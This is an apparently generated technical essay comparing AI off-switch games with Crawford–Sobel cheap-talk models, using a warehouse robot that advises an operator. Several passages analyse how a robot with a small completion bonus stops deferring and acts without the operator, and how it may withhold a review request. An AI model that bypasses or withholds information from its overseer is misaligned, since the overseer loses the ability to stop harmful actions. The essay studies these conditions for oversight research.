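# Whether common-payoff off-switch results are a continuous limit of biased cheap talk

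## Background: an AI with an off switch and an adviser with a bias

Off-switch games are mathematical models of a machine that can either act on its own or wait for a human who has the power to stop it. Cheap-talk games are older models, from economics, of an expert who advises a decision-maker and whose goals may differ slightly from the decision-maker's. The two overlap when the machine knows something the human does not, because the quality of her decision then depends on what the machine tells her. Most work on off-switch games assumes that both sides want exactly the same thing, while most work on cheap talk assumes a difference, often a small one. This suggests that the off-switch results are the limit of the cheap-talk results as the difference shrinks to zero. Whether they are depends partly on which results one compares and partly on what counts as a limit.

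Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example that combines the off switch and the adviser. A mobile robot picks items from warehouse shelves, supervised by a floor operator with no background in robotics. The robot proposes a fast grab from the top shelf. Its cameras and force sensors show a partly collapsed bracket, and the grab would topple the stack into the aisle. The operator cannot read the sensors. Tong sets the grab's value to her at +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if the bracket is failing, and the value of calling it off at 0. She initially puts the probability of a failing bracket at 0.30, so the grab has an expected value of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 49 and looks worth making. Tong notes that the same structure fits a coding agent that has found a bug its proposed rewrite would expose, and whose overseer is a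 chief executive who cannot inspect the code.

### The pieces of the game

The robot is the sender and the operator is the receiver. The state is the fact that determines how good each action is, here the condition of the bracket. The robot's knowledge of the state is private information. A message is whatever the robot transmits before the decision, whether a full report or just a request for review. The action is what then happens at the rack, and a payoff is the number a party assigns to an action in a given state. The robot defers if it waits and lets the operator decide whether the grab goes ahead.

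With a common payoff, the robot and the operator receive the same payoff from every outcome, so the robot also loses 840 if a stack topples. Now suppose that its designers also rewarded it for completed picks, so that it receives an extra 50 whenever a grab goes through. That extra is a payoff bonus (δ), the form that bias takes when the only choice is between going ahead and stopping. When the receiver chooses along a scale, bias (b) is the distance between the choice the robot prefers and the one that is best for the receiver. Suppose the operator can set the arm's speed anywhere between 0 and 1, and the state is the speed that would be best for her. A robot with a bias of 0.12 would like the arm to run 0.12 faster than that in every state.

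Messages are cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, the receiver cannot verify them, and they bind no one. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) adds that this rules out an aversion to lying, later punishment for lies, and advance commitment to telling the truth. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models giving advice usually fit this description, since they write after seeing the relevant input and cannot bind themselves to a reporting rule that outsiders can check. If a developer could prove to users how a model reports, that would change the game being played. Tong's robot is a slightly different case because a request for review costs 100.

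An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for what the sender sends in each state and one for how the receiver responds to each message, such that neither party gains by deviating alone. The receiver's beliefs must also follow from the strategies. If the robot asks for review only when the bracket is failing, an operator who receives a request must conclude that the bracket is failing. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, write out these conditions for the off-switch problem, but with the human as the sender, because in the original version she has private information about her own preferences. A comparison with biased advice requires the robot to be the sender and the human to be the receiver.

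### Two results that look like neighbours

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original model, in which a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human's verdict. The human knows what the action is worth to her, and the robot's payoff is the same as hers. If she is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, since she will stop the action exactly when it would harm her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm her.

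That argument assumes the human knows everything relevant, but the warehouse operator does not. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each side see only part of the state, then added a round of cheap talk. They proved that if the AI has at least as many messages as possible observations, there is an optimal joint plan in which the AI always defers. In the warehouse, the robot reports the bracket and waits, the operator stops the grab, and deferring does not lower their shared payoff.

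Wolitzky's (2024) lecture notes, *Cheap Talk*, trace cheap-talk theory to the economist Thomas Schelling, who noted in 1960 that talk has different effects when interests coincide and when they conflict. A sender whose interests are identical to the receiver's can reveal everything and be believed. When their interests are opposed, nothing useful gets through, because any response that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would then send a different message. Schelling did not regard conflict and common interest as separate subjects. In the preface to a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy who had thought they were separable until he read the book.

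Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled the cases between these extremes. They showed that a biased sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the state. If the operator took exact reports of her best arm speed at face value, a robot with a bias of 0.12 would report 0.52 when the best speed was 0.40, and she would soon stop believing it. Interval reports remain credible because the robot can exaggerate only by naming a higher interval, which usually leads to a speed above even the one it wants. *Truthful AI Advisors* lists the exact intervals for the uniform–quadratic model, where every state is equally likely and losses equal the squared distance from each party's ideal. At a bias of 0.12 there are two intervals. "Low" covers states below 0.26 and leads the operator to set 0.13, while "high" covers the rest and leads her to set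 0.63. At the border state of 0.26, the robot wants 0.38, which is 0.25 away from either speed, so it is indifferent between the two reports. At a bias of 0.01 there are seven intervals.

Crawford and Sobel also proved, under further assumptions, that if the parties coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better as preferences grow more alike. This is the main reason to expect a smooth transition to the common-payoff case.

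Two states are too few to test that expectation. A warehouse robot with a bonus of 50 still loses 790 when the stack falls, so it wants the grab stopped, and it reports honestly at any bonus below 840. Wolitzky gives an example with four states spaced a quarter apart. Honest reporting fails at a bias of 3/16, because a sender in the lowest state can report the next state up and get an action 1/16 from its ideal instead of 3/16. Honest reporting holds up to a bias of 1/8, half the gap between states. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) gives the threshold for K states as 1/(2(K−1)), which falls towards zero as the number of states grows. With coarse states, full revelation (the receiver learns the state exactly) is therefore possible before the bias reaches zero, so the question of a limit arises only when states are finely graded.

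### What a planner picks and what two agents reach

Garber and colleagues prove their result for optimal policy pairs, which are pairs of strategies with the highest expected common payoff, as if one planner had chosen both. Every such pair is an equilibrium because, as *On the NP-completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* explains, a party who gained by deviating would raise the shared payoff above its maximum, which is impossible.

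The converse fails, as the warehouse example shows. Tong gives even odds that this operator is someone who would want a dangerous grab stopped. Under the planner's rules, the robot asks for review only when the bracket is failing, and an operator of this kind halts the grab when asked. These rules gain 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 on average compared with never asking. But if the operator does not read a request as a sign of danger, she goes by her prior estimate of +49 and would let the grab proceed even if asked. The robot foresees this and does not ask, so the stack comes down when the bracket is failing. Tong presents this as the behaviour of a short-sighted human, but it is also an equilibrium. The robot would not gain by asking, because a request would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, and the operator would not gain by changing her response to a request,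 because she never receives one. In both versions, the two parties have the same goal and the robot knows the same facts.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) notes that in games where all players bear the same costs, a poor equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which brought optimal policy pairs into this field, describes the optimal pair as the best that human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the private information arrives. It also says that finding this pair is not the same as solving the game.

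Even two parties who both aim for the best outcome can miss it, because there may be several optimal pairs of strategies that use different ways of communicating, as Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of cheap-talk experiments, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) retell an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A sexton hangs no lantern, one or two in a belfry to tell Paul Revere whether the British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea. Each of the six possible one-to-one codes works perfectly as long as the sexton and Revere use the same one. There are also equilibria in which the lanterns mean nothing and Revere ignores them, which economists call babbling. Blume and colleagues stress that the idea of equilibrium does not explain how players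 arrive at one, or whether they do.

Equilibrium is also an assumption, but a weaker one than optimality. It requires each party's policy to be a best response to the other's, while an optimal policy pair must also give the parties at least as high a shared payoff as any other pair. The difference matters for the comparison because Crawford and Sobel described all the equilibria of their game, good and bad. Once there is a bias, the parties no longer share a single payoff that a planner could maximise, and the nearest counterpart to the optimal pair is the most informative equilibrium. Whether that equilibrium approaches the planner's solution as the bias shrinks is a narrower question than where two separate agents will end up. Crawford observed that babbling equilibria persist even when preferences are identical. Garber and colleagues leave other solution concepts, including equilibria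 between parties who start from different beliefs, to future work.

### Three senses of "continuous limit"

We can study the limit using a sequence of games whose bias shrinks to zero, choosing one equilibrium in each, normally the most informative. We might hope for three kinds of continuity. Continuity of loss means that the receiver's expected shortfall compared with knowing the state tends to zero. Continuity of actions means that, in each fixed state, the action taken tends to the one the receiver would have chosen had she known the state. Continuity of deference means that the AI still waits for the human's decision once the bias is small enough.

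The receiver's loss is an average over states, so it can be small even when the action in one state is much worse than average. At a bias of 0.01 in the uniform–quadratic model, the loss is about 0.0033. In the top state, where the best speed is 1, the operator sets 0.869, and the squared error is about 0.017, five times the average. Both numbers shrink along with the bias in this model, but the average can also vanish while the error in one state remains. Suppose a robot reports truthfully except when the best speed is within b, the bias, of the maximum, when it reports 0.5. (This is an invented pattern of play and not an equilibrium of the standard model.) The average loss vanishes as b shrinks because the bad states become less probable, but in the top state the operator gets the wrong speed at every positive bias. This cannot happen with finitely many states, each with positive probability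 and a single best action, because a vanishing loss then requires the right action in every state. Conversely, actions can become right in each state while the loss stays the same, but only if the remaining mistakes grow more harmful as fast as they grow rarer, which is impossible when payoffs are bounded and vary smoothly with the action.

A robot can keep deferring to its operator even when doing so prevents no losses. Suppose waiting is free, the robot cannot stop itself, and its messages carry no information. The robot then waits every time. The operator, relying on her prior, lets every grab proceed and loses 840 in the 30 per cent of cases where the bracket is failing, an expected loss of 252. Neither party can do better by changing only its own strategy, even though their payoffs are identical.

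The opposite failure comes from a robot that knows the state exactly and has a small bonus δ. Suppose that the harm from a grab can take any value, and that the robot bypasses the operator and acts whenever its own payoff is positive. It then goes wrong only where the harm to her is less than δ, so her loss never exceeds δ. In any given state with nonzero harm or benefit, the action is right once δ is small enough. Yet the robot never defers, because waiting cannot get it anything better than acting alone. At zero bias it is exactly indifferent between reporting honestly to the operator and deciding for itself, so even the smallest bonus can end its deference. Deference is more robust in the original off-switch game, where the human knows something the robot does not. A robot that is unsure of the action's worth does strictly better by waiting, so it can have some bias and still defer.

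## 1982: partition equilibria and the cost of a given bias

The warehouse arm-speed example is an instance of the uniform–quadratic model, which Crawford and Sobel used to illustrate their theory. The model's equilibria have exact formulas, so we can calculate how much a given bias reduces the operator's payoff and how that loss changes as the bias shrinks.

The operator's best speed, t, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and she sets a speed a. Her loss is (a − t)², and the robot's is (a − t − b)². A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare compares the two parties to an adviser and a decision-maker who agree that a weaker economy calls for lower interest rates but disagree about how low. The operator and the robot both know b, so the operator knows the robot's motives and is uncertain only about t.

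When a message leaves several states possible, she does best by setting their average, which minimises the expected squared error. If she learns nothing, she sets 0.5 and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she learns t exactly, her loss is zero. Her expected loss in the most informative equilibrium falls within this range.

### Why honest reports fail at any positive bias

If the operator takes reports at face value, the robot does better to report t + b than t, as in the earlier example of 0.52 and 0.40. Its loss is b² if it reports honestly and zero if it exaggerates, so it gains b² by exaggerating. (When t is within b of the maximum, the most it can report is 1, and it gains less.) At a bias of 0.01 the gain is only 0.0001, but lying carries no penalty, so any gain is enough to rule out honest reporting as an equilibrium.

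Every equilibrium at a positive bias loses some information, even though the operator knows b. Under any code that lets her work out t exactly, the robot in state t can send the message that belongs to state t + b and get the speed it wants. For example, if the robot always reports t + b and she subtracts b to recover t, the robot would rather report t + 2b. If she then subtracts 2b, it would rather report t + 3b.

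A given bias also causes at least a minimum loss, because the actions the receiver takes in equilibrium cannot lie arbitrarily close together. Utgoff (2005) goes through Crawford and Sobel's argument for this in *Credible Signaling in the "Letter of Recommendation" Game*. If the robot brings about a speed u in some states and a higher speed v in others, then in some border state it is indifferent between them, so its ideal speed there is halfway between u and v. Above the border it prefers v, so it brings about u only in states at or below the border. Since u is the average of those states, u cannot lie above the border either. The border state is b below the robot's ideal speed there, and hence b below the halfway point. So u is at least b below the halfway point, and u and v are at least 2b apart.

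Only finitely many speeds fit between 0 and 1 with gaps of at least 2b. At a bias of 0.01 this bound is 51, but the true maximum is seven because the gaps have to widen as the speeds rise.

### Why each interval is 4b longer than the one before

In a partition equilibrium the robot reports which interval contains t, and the operator sets the midpoint of that interval. Consider the border between an interval of length L and the next one up, of length L′. The lower midpoint is L/2 below the border and the upper midpoint is L′/2 above it. A robot whose state is exactly on the border wants a speed b above it, and must be indifferent between the two midpoints. If it preferred one of them, so would robots in states just across the border, and they would name the wrong interval. Setting the two distances equal gives

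b + L/2 = L′/2 − b, and therefore L′ = L + 4b.

No further condition is needed. The robot always prefers the available speed nearest to t + b, so if it is indifferent at a border, it prefers the lower speed in every state below that border and the higher speed in every state above it. It therefore never gains by naming an interval that does not contain t.

Equal intervals would fail this test because robots just below a border would claim to be above it. Lengthening the upper interval moves its midpoint further away, until exaggerating would overshoot the robot's target by as much as honesty undershoots it. The same argument applies at every border, so each interval must be longer than the one below it.

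If the first interval has length ℓ, then N intervals have lengths ℓ, ℓ + 4b, ℓ + 8b and so on up to ℓ + 4b(N − 1). Together they must fill the range from 0 to 1, so Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1, and

ℓ = (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N.

This length is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Two intervals are possible only when the bias is below 1/4, three when it is below 1/12, four when it is below 1/24, and seven when it is below 1/84. The largest N is −1/2 + ½√(1 + 2/b), rounded up to a whole number. (Utgoff adds 1 to this expression and rounds down, which gives the same answer except at a threshold such as b = 1/4, where it counts an interval of zero length.) For a small bias, the largest N is close to 1/√(2b), so the bias must fall to a hundredth of its previous value for the operator to get about ten times as many intervals.

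At a bias of 0.01 the first interval is 0.16/7 long, or about 0.023, and each later one adds 0.04:

| Interval | States | Length | Speed set | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.023 to 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 3 | 0.086 to 0.189 | 0.103 | 0.137 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.189 to 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.260 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.331 to 0.514 | 0.183 | 0.423 | 0.091 |
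| 6 | 0.514 to 0.737 | 0.223 | 0.626 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 0.737 to 1 | 0.263 | 0.869 | 0.131 |

In every state, the robot prefers an action 0.01 higher than the operator does, yet its highest message covers an interval more than eleven times as wide as its lowest. The top two intervals contain just under half of the states and account for nearly three quarters of the operator's expected loss.

### What the bias costs the receiver

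Within an interval of length L, the operator's expected squared error is L²/12. The state falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12 to her loss, and *Truthful AI Advisors* gives the total in this form, as a sum over the intervals. To get a formula in b and N, note that the average length is 1/N and that the lengths are spread symmetrically around it in steps of 4b. When we cube and add them, the terms with odd powers of the deviations cancel, which leaves

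receiver loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first part is what the operator would lose if the N intervals were equal in length, and the second is the extra loss from their being unequal. Adding an interval reduces the first part and increases the second. Going from N to N + 1 intervals lowers the total exactly when b is less than 1/(2N(N + 1)), which is also the condition for N + 1 intervals to be possible. The operator therefore benefits from another interval whenever one is possible.

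When the bias b is small and N is as large as possible, N² is close to 1/(2b). Each term in the formula is then about b/6, so the loss is about b/3. About half of the loss comes from having finitely many intervals and half from their unequal lengths.

| Bias b | Intervals N | Receiver loss | b/3 | Loss as share of 1/12 | Worst error | √(2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0333 | 37% | 0.350 | 0.447 |
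| 0.01 | 7 | 0.00330 | 0.00333 | 4.0% | 0.131 | 0.141 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.000333 | 0.000333 | 0.40% | 0.0437 | 0.0447 |

(At a bias of 0.1 the border is at 0.3 and the two speeds are 0.15 and 0.65. Utgoff gives the border as 3/20, which is actually the lower speed.)

The approximation is good even at biases that are not very small. For any bias b up to 1/4, the loss lies between b(1 − b)/3 and b/3, so at a bias of 1 per cent the figure b/3 is at most about 1 per cent too high. The lower limit holds because 1/(12N²) and b²N²/3 have a product of b²/36 for every N, and two positive numbers with that product add up to at least b/3. Subtracting the remaining b²/3 in the formula gives b(1 − b)/3. The upper limit holds because substituting the threshold values of b into the loss formula gives a loss of exactly b/3, and between thresholds the loss is slightly below b/3.

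The operator's loss changes continuously with the bias, even though the number of intervals jumps. At a bias of 1/4 or more, the robot can tell the operator nothing and her loss is 1/12. Putting N = 2 and b = 1/4 into the formula gives 1/48 + 1/16, which is also 1/12, because the second interval has zero length when it first becomes possible. At a bias of 0.24, that interval covers only the states below 0.02, and the loss is slightly lower, at 0.078. The same thing happens at every later threshold, where a new interval appears at the bottom of the range with zero length and grows as the bias falls. The slope of the loss does change at a threshold. Reducing the bias from 0.26 to 0.25 leaves the loss unchanged, while reducing it from 0.25 to 0.24 lowers the loss by about 0.005.

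So in this model the receiver's loss is continuous in the bias and tends to zero with it, as one would hope from the common-payoff result. But the loss shrinks only roughly in proportion to the bias, whereas a small mistake in an objective usually has an even smaller effect on the result. If the operator let the robot set the speed itself, for instance, a bias of b would give her a loss of only b². With communication, her loss is about b/3, which is 33 times as large at a bias of 0.01.

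The robot is also worse off. *Truthful AI Advisors* shows that its expected loss is the operator's loss plus b², so at a bias of 0.01 it loses 0.0034. If it reported honestly and she believed it, it would lose 0.0001. The robot doesn't get higher speeds on average, either. The operator always sets her speed to the average of the states that a message leaves open, so her average speed over all states is 0.5 in every equilibrium, the same as under honest reporting. Both parties would gain if the robot could commit to honesty before learning t. Once it knows t, however, it would gain b² by exaggerating if she believed it, and she knows this.

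### Errors in individual states

Convergence looks faster when measured by squared loss than by the error in the arm's speed. An average squared error of b/3 corresponds to a typical speed error of about √(b/3), which is 0.057 at a bias of 0.01. To halve that typical error, the robot's designers would have to cut the bias to a quarter of its value.

The largest errors occur in the top interval. Its length is 1/N + 2b(N − 1), and the operator's speed is wrong by half of that at either end:

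worst error = 1/(2N) + b(N − 1).

With N close to 1/√(2b), the two parts are each about √(2b)/2, so the worst error is close to √(2b). More precisely, it lies between √(2b) − b and √(2b) for any bias up to 1/4. At a bias of 0.01, the worst error is 0.131, thirteen times the disagreement between the two parties. At 0.001, it falls to 0.044, but that is about 44 times the disagreement. The error goes in both directions. At a bias of 0.01, the operator's speed is too slow in the top state, and when the best speed is just above 0.737, it is faster than even the robot would want.

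*Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé 2022) derives an approximation for small biases that provides an independent check. It replaces the step-by-step construction of intervals with a differential equation for how coarsely the sender communicates each state. In the uniform–quadratic model, the equation implies that the interval around state t has a squared length of about 8bt. At the top of the range this gives a length of √(8b), half of which is √(2b). Averaging 8bt/12 over all states gives b/3, which agrees with the loss formula. The approximation also works well in the middle of the range. At a bias of 0.01, it gives a length of 0.141 for the interval around 0.25, and the true length is 0.143.

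Because the worst error tends to zero, the speed in every state converges to the right one, so the model has continuity of actions as well as continuity of loss at zero bias. But reducing the bias can make the outcome worse in some states. Suppose the best speed is 0.5. At a bias of 1/4 the operator has no information and sets 0.5, which is exactly right. As the bias falls from 1/4 towards 1/24, her average loss drops from 0.083 to 0.014, but the speed she sets in this state climbs from 0.5 to 0.75. When the bias passes 1/24, the border of the top interval moves above 0.5, so the robot names the interval below and the speed jumps from 0.75 to 0.33.

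The robot is indifferent to that jump because at a bias of 1/24 it wants a speed of about 0.54, which is equally far from both speeds. The operator prefers 0.33 because it is closer to the 0.5 she wants. Her average loss does not jump, though, because only a handful of states lie exactly on a border at any given bias. Someone who tested an adviser on a single case while gradually reducing its bias could therefore see the advice get worse for a long stretch and then change abruptly, even in a model where the average result improves smoothly.

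### What Crawford and Sobel proved for general payoffs

Crawford and Sobel's main theorem does not need equally likely states or squared losses. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, restate its assumptions. The state lies between 0 and 1 and has a smooth distribution. Each party's payoff is a smooth function of the action and the state, with a single best action in each state. A higher state raises that best action and makes higher actions more attractive in general. The sender's best action is above the receiver's in every state. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, write the bias b into the payoffs explicitly. The sender's payoff equals the receiver's at b = 0, and increasing b always makes higher actions more attractive to the sender.

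Under these assumptions, the number of distinct actions the receiver can take in an equilibrium has a maximum, N\*. For every whole number from 1 to N\*, there is at least one equilibrium with that many actions. All equilibria have the partition form, up to differences that do not affect the outcome.

N\* is finite because of the gaps between equilibrium actions. The two parties' best actions differ in every state, and since they vary continuously over a closed range, they differ by at least some positive minimum. Any two equilibrium actions are at least that far apart. The construction of the equilibria starts at the bottom of the range, with a choice of where the first interval ends. The sender's indifference at that border determines where the second interval ends, which determines the third, and so on until the next interval would run past 1. As the first border moves gradually down from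 1 towards 0, the number of intervals that fit changes by at most one at a time, and at each change the last border lands exactly on 1, which completes an equilibrium. The count therefore takes every value from 1 to N\*.

This theorem holds, but its original proof contained incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) showed this with a counterexample and gave a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

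The claim that the receiver does better as preferences grow more alike requires a further assumption, which Chen and colleagues call the monotonicity condition. Under this condition, if two sequences of intervals are built from the same starting point by the rule just described, the sequence with the longer first interval also has higher borders at every later step. The uniform–quadratic model satisfies the condition because its kth interval ends at kℓ + 2k(k − 1)b, which increases with the first interval's length, ℓ. When the condition holds, each possible number of intervals has exactly one equilibrium partition, and both parties' expected payoffs increase with that number.

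Joel Sobel's (2007) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, list two more consequences of the condition. A larger bias reduces the maximum number of intervals, and for a fixed number of intervals it lowers both parties' expected payoffs. Together, these facts give the 1982 result. As the bias falls, the receiver gains from better-placed borders and sometimes from an additional interval.

The ranking concerns expectations before the sender learns the state. Chen and colleagues point out that whenever there are several equilibria, the sender gets its favourite action from babbling in some state, which is 0.5 − b in the uniform–quadratic model. They also call the standard label "most informative equilibrium" misleading, because adding an interval usually moves all the borders instead of subdividing the existing intervals. At a bias of 0.01, for example, best speeds of 0.732 and 0.735 fall in different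 intervals in the six-interval equilibrium but in the same interval in the seven-interval equilibrium.

Neither result establishes what happens as the bias approaches zero. If the receiver's loss falls every time the bias falls, it must approach some value, but that value could be above zero. The argument about gaps gives only an upper bound on the number of actions. That bound grows without limit as the bias shrinks, but the actual number of actions might not. In the uniform–quadratic model, we know that it does from the formula for the largest N. Dilmé notes that for other distributions and payoffs the equilibrium conditions are hard, and often impossible, to solve.

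The theorem also does not cover zero bias, because it assumes that the two parties' best actions differ in every state. If we set b = 0 in the uniform–quadratic model, the intervals all have the same length, and the receiver's loss with N of them is 1/(12N²). N has no upper limit, so there is no most informative equilibrium in the sense used for positive biases. Full revelation, which is an equilibrium only at zero bias, takes its place. Its loss is zero, which is the limit of b/3 as b goes to zero.

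The missing step for general payoffs came later, when Spector (2000) showed in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences* that the most informative equilibrium converges towards full information as preferences come to coincide. In *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game*, Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014) describe their own proof for the general model as completing the analysis that Crawford and Sobel began.

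## 1993 to 2026: why uninformative equilibria remain at zero bias, and arguments against them

At zero bias, the uniform–quadratic model has many equilibria besides full revelation. For every whole number N, there is one with N equal intervals and a loss of 1/(12N²); when N = 1, it is babbling. Each border lies halfway between the midpoints of the intervals on either side, so the robot has no reason to name the wrong interval.

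There are no other equilibrium outcomes. Suppose the operator sometimes sets speed u and sometimes u + d, but never a speed in between. The robot then brings about u in every state from u to u + d/2. Because u must be the average of the states that lead to it, those states must also extend down to u − d/2. That point is either the bottom of the range or the border with the states that lead to speed u − d. Repeating the argument in both directions gives equal intervals throughout.

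If there is no such gap, she uses a continuous range of speeds, and that range must run from 0 to 1. If it began at 0.2, every state below 0.2 would lead to a speed of 0.2, but her best response to those states is their average, 0.1. The robot then gets exactly the right speed in every state. A mixture of exact and vague reporting is not an equilibrium. If the robot gave exact reports up to 0.5 and a single message above that, she would answer the single message with 0.75, and a robot whose best speed was 0.52 would rather report 0.5.

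The loss formula for positive bias shows where each of these equilibria comes from:

| Intervals | Exists at biases | Loss at b = 0.01 | Loss at b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | all | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | below 1/4 | 0.0209 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | below 1/12 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 |
| 7 | below 1/84 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
| Full revelation | zero only | none | 0 |

As the bias shrinks to zero with the number of intervals fixed, the borders and the loss move smoothly to their zero-bias values. The operator's loss from babbling is 1/12 at every bias. The set of equilibria therefore does not jump at zero. Every zero-bias equilibrium is the limit of equilibria with positive bias, and full revelation is the limit of any sequence in which the number of intervals grows without bound. Different ways of selecting equilibria lead to different limits, including the common-payoff optimum and babbling,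 so any claim that the optimum is *the* limit needs a reason to select the informative sequence.

The usual argument against uninformative equilibria is that both parties expect to do better in equilibria with more intervals. Chen and colleagues find this unconvincing at a positive bias, because senders in different states disagree about which equilibrium they prefer. That objection doesn't apply at zero bias, where full revelation gives both parties their best payoff in every state and babbling does equally well only in state 0.5. Another objection still applies at zero bias. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, argues that choosing an equilibrium because it is best for everyone is a principle from cooperative game theory, and is somewhat ad hoc when the parties choose separately.

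### A game with two states and one goal

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, use a very small example to show why babbling is hard to rule out even when interests are identical. The state is low or high with equal probability, and so are the two available actions and the two messages. Both players receive 2 if the action matches the state and 0 if it does not. A literal sender sends the message that matches the state, and a literal receiver takes the action that the message names. Reversed players do the opposite. The table gives the expected payoff, which is the same for both:

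| Sender | Receiver always high | Receiver literal | Receiver reversed | Receiver always low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always "low" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two literal players communicate perfectly, and so do two reversed players. In another equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to choose between literal and reversed. The messages then carry no information, and every strategy has an expected payoff of 1 against the other player's coin toss, so neither player can gain by changing.

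Economists have several tests, called refinements, for discarding implausible equilibria. Many of them restrict what a receiver may conclude from a message that is never sent in equilibrium. These restrictions have no effect on the coin-toss equilibrium, where both messages occur equally often in both states. Chen and colleagues point out that, more generally, players can reach any equilibrium outcome while using every message, because messages don't directly affect payoffs.

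Other refinements rule out equilibria that don't survive small mistakes, but the uninformative equilibrium survives them. If the sender occasionally uses the literal code by accident, it can deliberately use the reversed code slightly more often, which keeps the two codes equally frequent and the receiver indifferent. Gordon and colleagues consider the equilibrium implausible, but it passes the standard tests up to strategic stability, one of the most demanding.

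Weak dominance does not rule out uninformative equilibria either. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never gives a lower payoff and sometimes gives a higher one. Taking the messages literally does not weakly dominate ignoring them, because against a sender who reverses their meanings, a literal receiver gets 0 and a receiver who ignores them gets 1.

Gordon and colleagues therefore assume that the players share an order on messages. Both know that "high" never goes with a lower state or a lower action than "low" does. That removes the reversed strategies:

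| Sender | Receiver always high | Receiver literal | Receiver always low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "high" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Literal | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Always "low" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The literal strategy now never yields a lower payoff than a constant one, and it yields a higher payoff against a literal partner. Deleting the weakly dominated strategies therefore leaves only perfect communication. The order would not have been enough without this deletion, because a sender who always sends "low" and a receiver who always takes the low action are still in equilibrium in the smaller table. The argument requires only that the players agree on which message is higher and that each knows the other agrees, not that they share a full language.

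### Claims in a common language

A different argument assumes a richer shared language. *Meaning and credibility in the lab (2018)* explains that a message nobody uses in equilibrium has no meaning based on established use. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, argues that players who already share a language such as English would still understand the literal meaning of such a message, which he calls a neologism, and would only have to decide whether to believe it.

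Suppose the robot departs from the equilibrium by claiming that the state lies in some set. The claim is credible if, when the operator believes it and responds optimally, the robot gains in exactly the states in that set. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no such claim is credible.

Babbling at zero bias fails the test. Under babbling, the operator sets 0.5. If the robot announces that the best speed lies between 2/3 and 1, and she believes it, she sets 5/6. The robot prefers 5/6 to 0.5 exactly when the best speed is above their midpoint, 2/3, so the claim is credible. Every equilibrium with finitely many intervals fails in the same way, because when the best speed lies in the top third of the top interval, the robot can credibly say so. Full revelation passes because the robot already gets its ideal speed in every state. At zero bias, the test therefore selects only the common-payoff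 optimum.

With a small positive bias b, it selects no equilibrium. If the top interval has length L, a robot can credibly claim that its state is in the top L/3 + 4b/3 of the range. In the seven-interval equilibrium at a bias of 0.01, the robot can credibly claim that its state is above 0.899. The claim would raise the speed from 0.869 to about 0.950. A robot in state 0.899 wants 0.909, which is halfway between those speeds, so it is indifferent between them, and robots in higher states prefer to make the claim.

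Accounts differ on which biases this result covers. Iwata's *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibility* reports that no equilibrium of the uniform–quadratic model is neologism-proof, without restricting the bias. Chen and colleagues restrict the result to cases with several equilibria, meaning biases below 1/4. A direct calculation puts the limit at 1/2. In the babbling equilibrium, the robot can credibly claim that its type is above 2/3 − 4b/3 if the bias b is below 1/2. At 1/2 or above, that claim would cover the whole range and no other claim is credible, so babbling is neologism-proof. Full revelation is neologism-proof at zero bias, but no equilibrium is neologism-proof when the bias is between zero and 1/2.

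Small changes to the test do not remove the jump. Chen and colleagues note that, of two related criteria, announcement-proofness also eliminates every equilibrium when there are several, while credible rationalizability eliminates none.

One reason to distrust the jump is that Farrell's test checks only the first step of an adjustment. If the operator came to expect robots above 0.899 to say so, she would also reinterpret the old top message, which would now cover only 0.737 to 0.899, and set 0.818 in response to it. A robot just below 0.899 would then find 0.950 closer to what it wants and would also claim to be above 0.899, so the claim would stop being credible. The claim that breaks babbling at zero bias also loses credibility this way, but there the adjustments lead to a better equilibrium, as the next subsections explain.

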